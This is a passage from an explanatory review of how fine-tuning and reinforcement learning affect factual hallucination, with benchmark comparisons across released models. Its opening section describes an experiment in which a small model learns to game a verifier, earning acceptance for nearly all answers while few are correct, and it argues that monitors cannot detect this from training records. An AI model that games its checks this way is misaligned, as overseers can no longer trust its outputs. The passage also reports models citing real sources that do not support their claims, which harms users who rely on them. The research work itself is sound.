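Moya and colleagues then tried a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. SFT used 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept and 40% that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

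A developer watching this run would see nothing wrong. The researchers prove that no monitor can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts from the training record alone, however detailed. The rewards and the training run would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were actually correct. A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses only the policy and the reference model, neither of which shows which accepted answers are wrong.

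Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to check whether they are actually correct. The method makes the errors found in these audits less likely, but removes any part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. Under their assumption about the verifier, accepted answers are either correct or accepted errors, so whatever probability the errors lose goes to correct answers. The digit model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

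The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in factual training. The prompts offered an easy way to cheat, and SFT had taught the model to use it. Evidence from factual questions is mixed. Human annotators found no errors that had been accepted as correct in the short answers of Yang and colleagues' models. In long answers, however, Li and colleagues' truthfulness model rated the trained policy's claims far more highly than outside checks did. This suggests that the truthfulness model missed some errors, although the test prompts may also have been harder.

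The remedy would also be harder to apply to facts. Factual checkers often reject true claims, so reducing accepted errors no longer guarantees more correct answers, and the model may become less likely to give correct answers that the checker rejects. A program can audit digits automatically, but a person may have to do research to audit a biography. Auditing even a quarter of the accepted rollouts in a large run would mean checking thousands of answers.

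### What released models show

Released models show the same patterns as A, B and C. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave both more correct answers and more false ones than the older o1 on PersonQA, an in-house test of facts about people. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated even more often than o3.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that can be used to compare models from many developers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the guessing rate from the example above, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Partly correct answers count in the denominator but not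 as wrong answers, so a model can lower this rate by giving incomplete answers as well as by abstaining.

When the AA-Omniscience test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the most accurate models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have the best net scores because they tended to guess. The highest net score was 4.8. By 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed a best score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same page, at 1%. It must have abstained or given a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many questions it could answer.

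In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, with a net score of 46. From these figures we can work out roughly what each model did:

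| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Carbon behaves more like A and Fable more like C. Fable is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. The model with the lowest hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, isn't among the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, at least nine points below Carbon. Memorising the public questions probably doesn't explain these scores, since models scored almost the same on the private ones.

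AA-Omniscience uses short questions, while HalluHard uses longer conversations on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. It has 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups. Outside coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judging model with web search then checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. In one example, a response cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although according to the paper its questions must have answers that don't change over time.

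Fan and colleagues tested models that newer ones have replaced, but their results clearly show how an error can change form. The table gives the share of claims with each problem on research questions, and a claim can have both problems.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
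| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Web search reduced both problems, but it was much better at fixing the sources. The share of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims with a missing or wrong source fell from 37% without search to 12% with it. A user who clicks on the link will therefore usually find a real paper and may not read far enough to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The remaining hallucinations are fewer but harder to catch with a quick check. Some of them probably occur because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, while the judge could.

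Search didn't reduce hallucination everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, however, because the judge makes mistakes. On about 120 research claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the content, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

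On the tasks that required citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn of the conversation to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. A reward that scores single answers doesn't directly penalise a false citation for causing errors later in the conversation.

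None of these figures can isolate the effect of SFT or RL, because released models differ in size, pre-training data, example answers and rewards, and a leaderboard tests only the final model. The rise in the best AA-Omniscience score from 4.8 to 44 could come from any of these differences. Accuracy and the guessing rate do not separate the effects of pre-training and post-training either, because RL can improve recall, and both SFT and RL can teach a model to abstain or to guess.

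Settings that involve no training can matter just as much. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 25.7% with high reasoning effort, while changing the effort barely affected Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary modes had almost the same average rates, 76.8% and 75.8%. Several entries on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard are labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model may answer some of the questions. To measure what each stage contributes, a developer would have to test the same model after pre-training, after SFT and after RL, with the same questions and settings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
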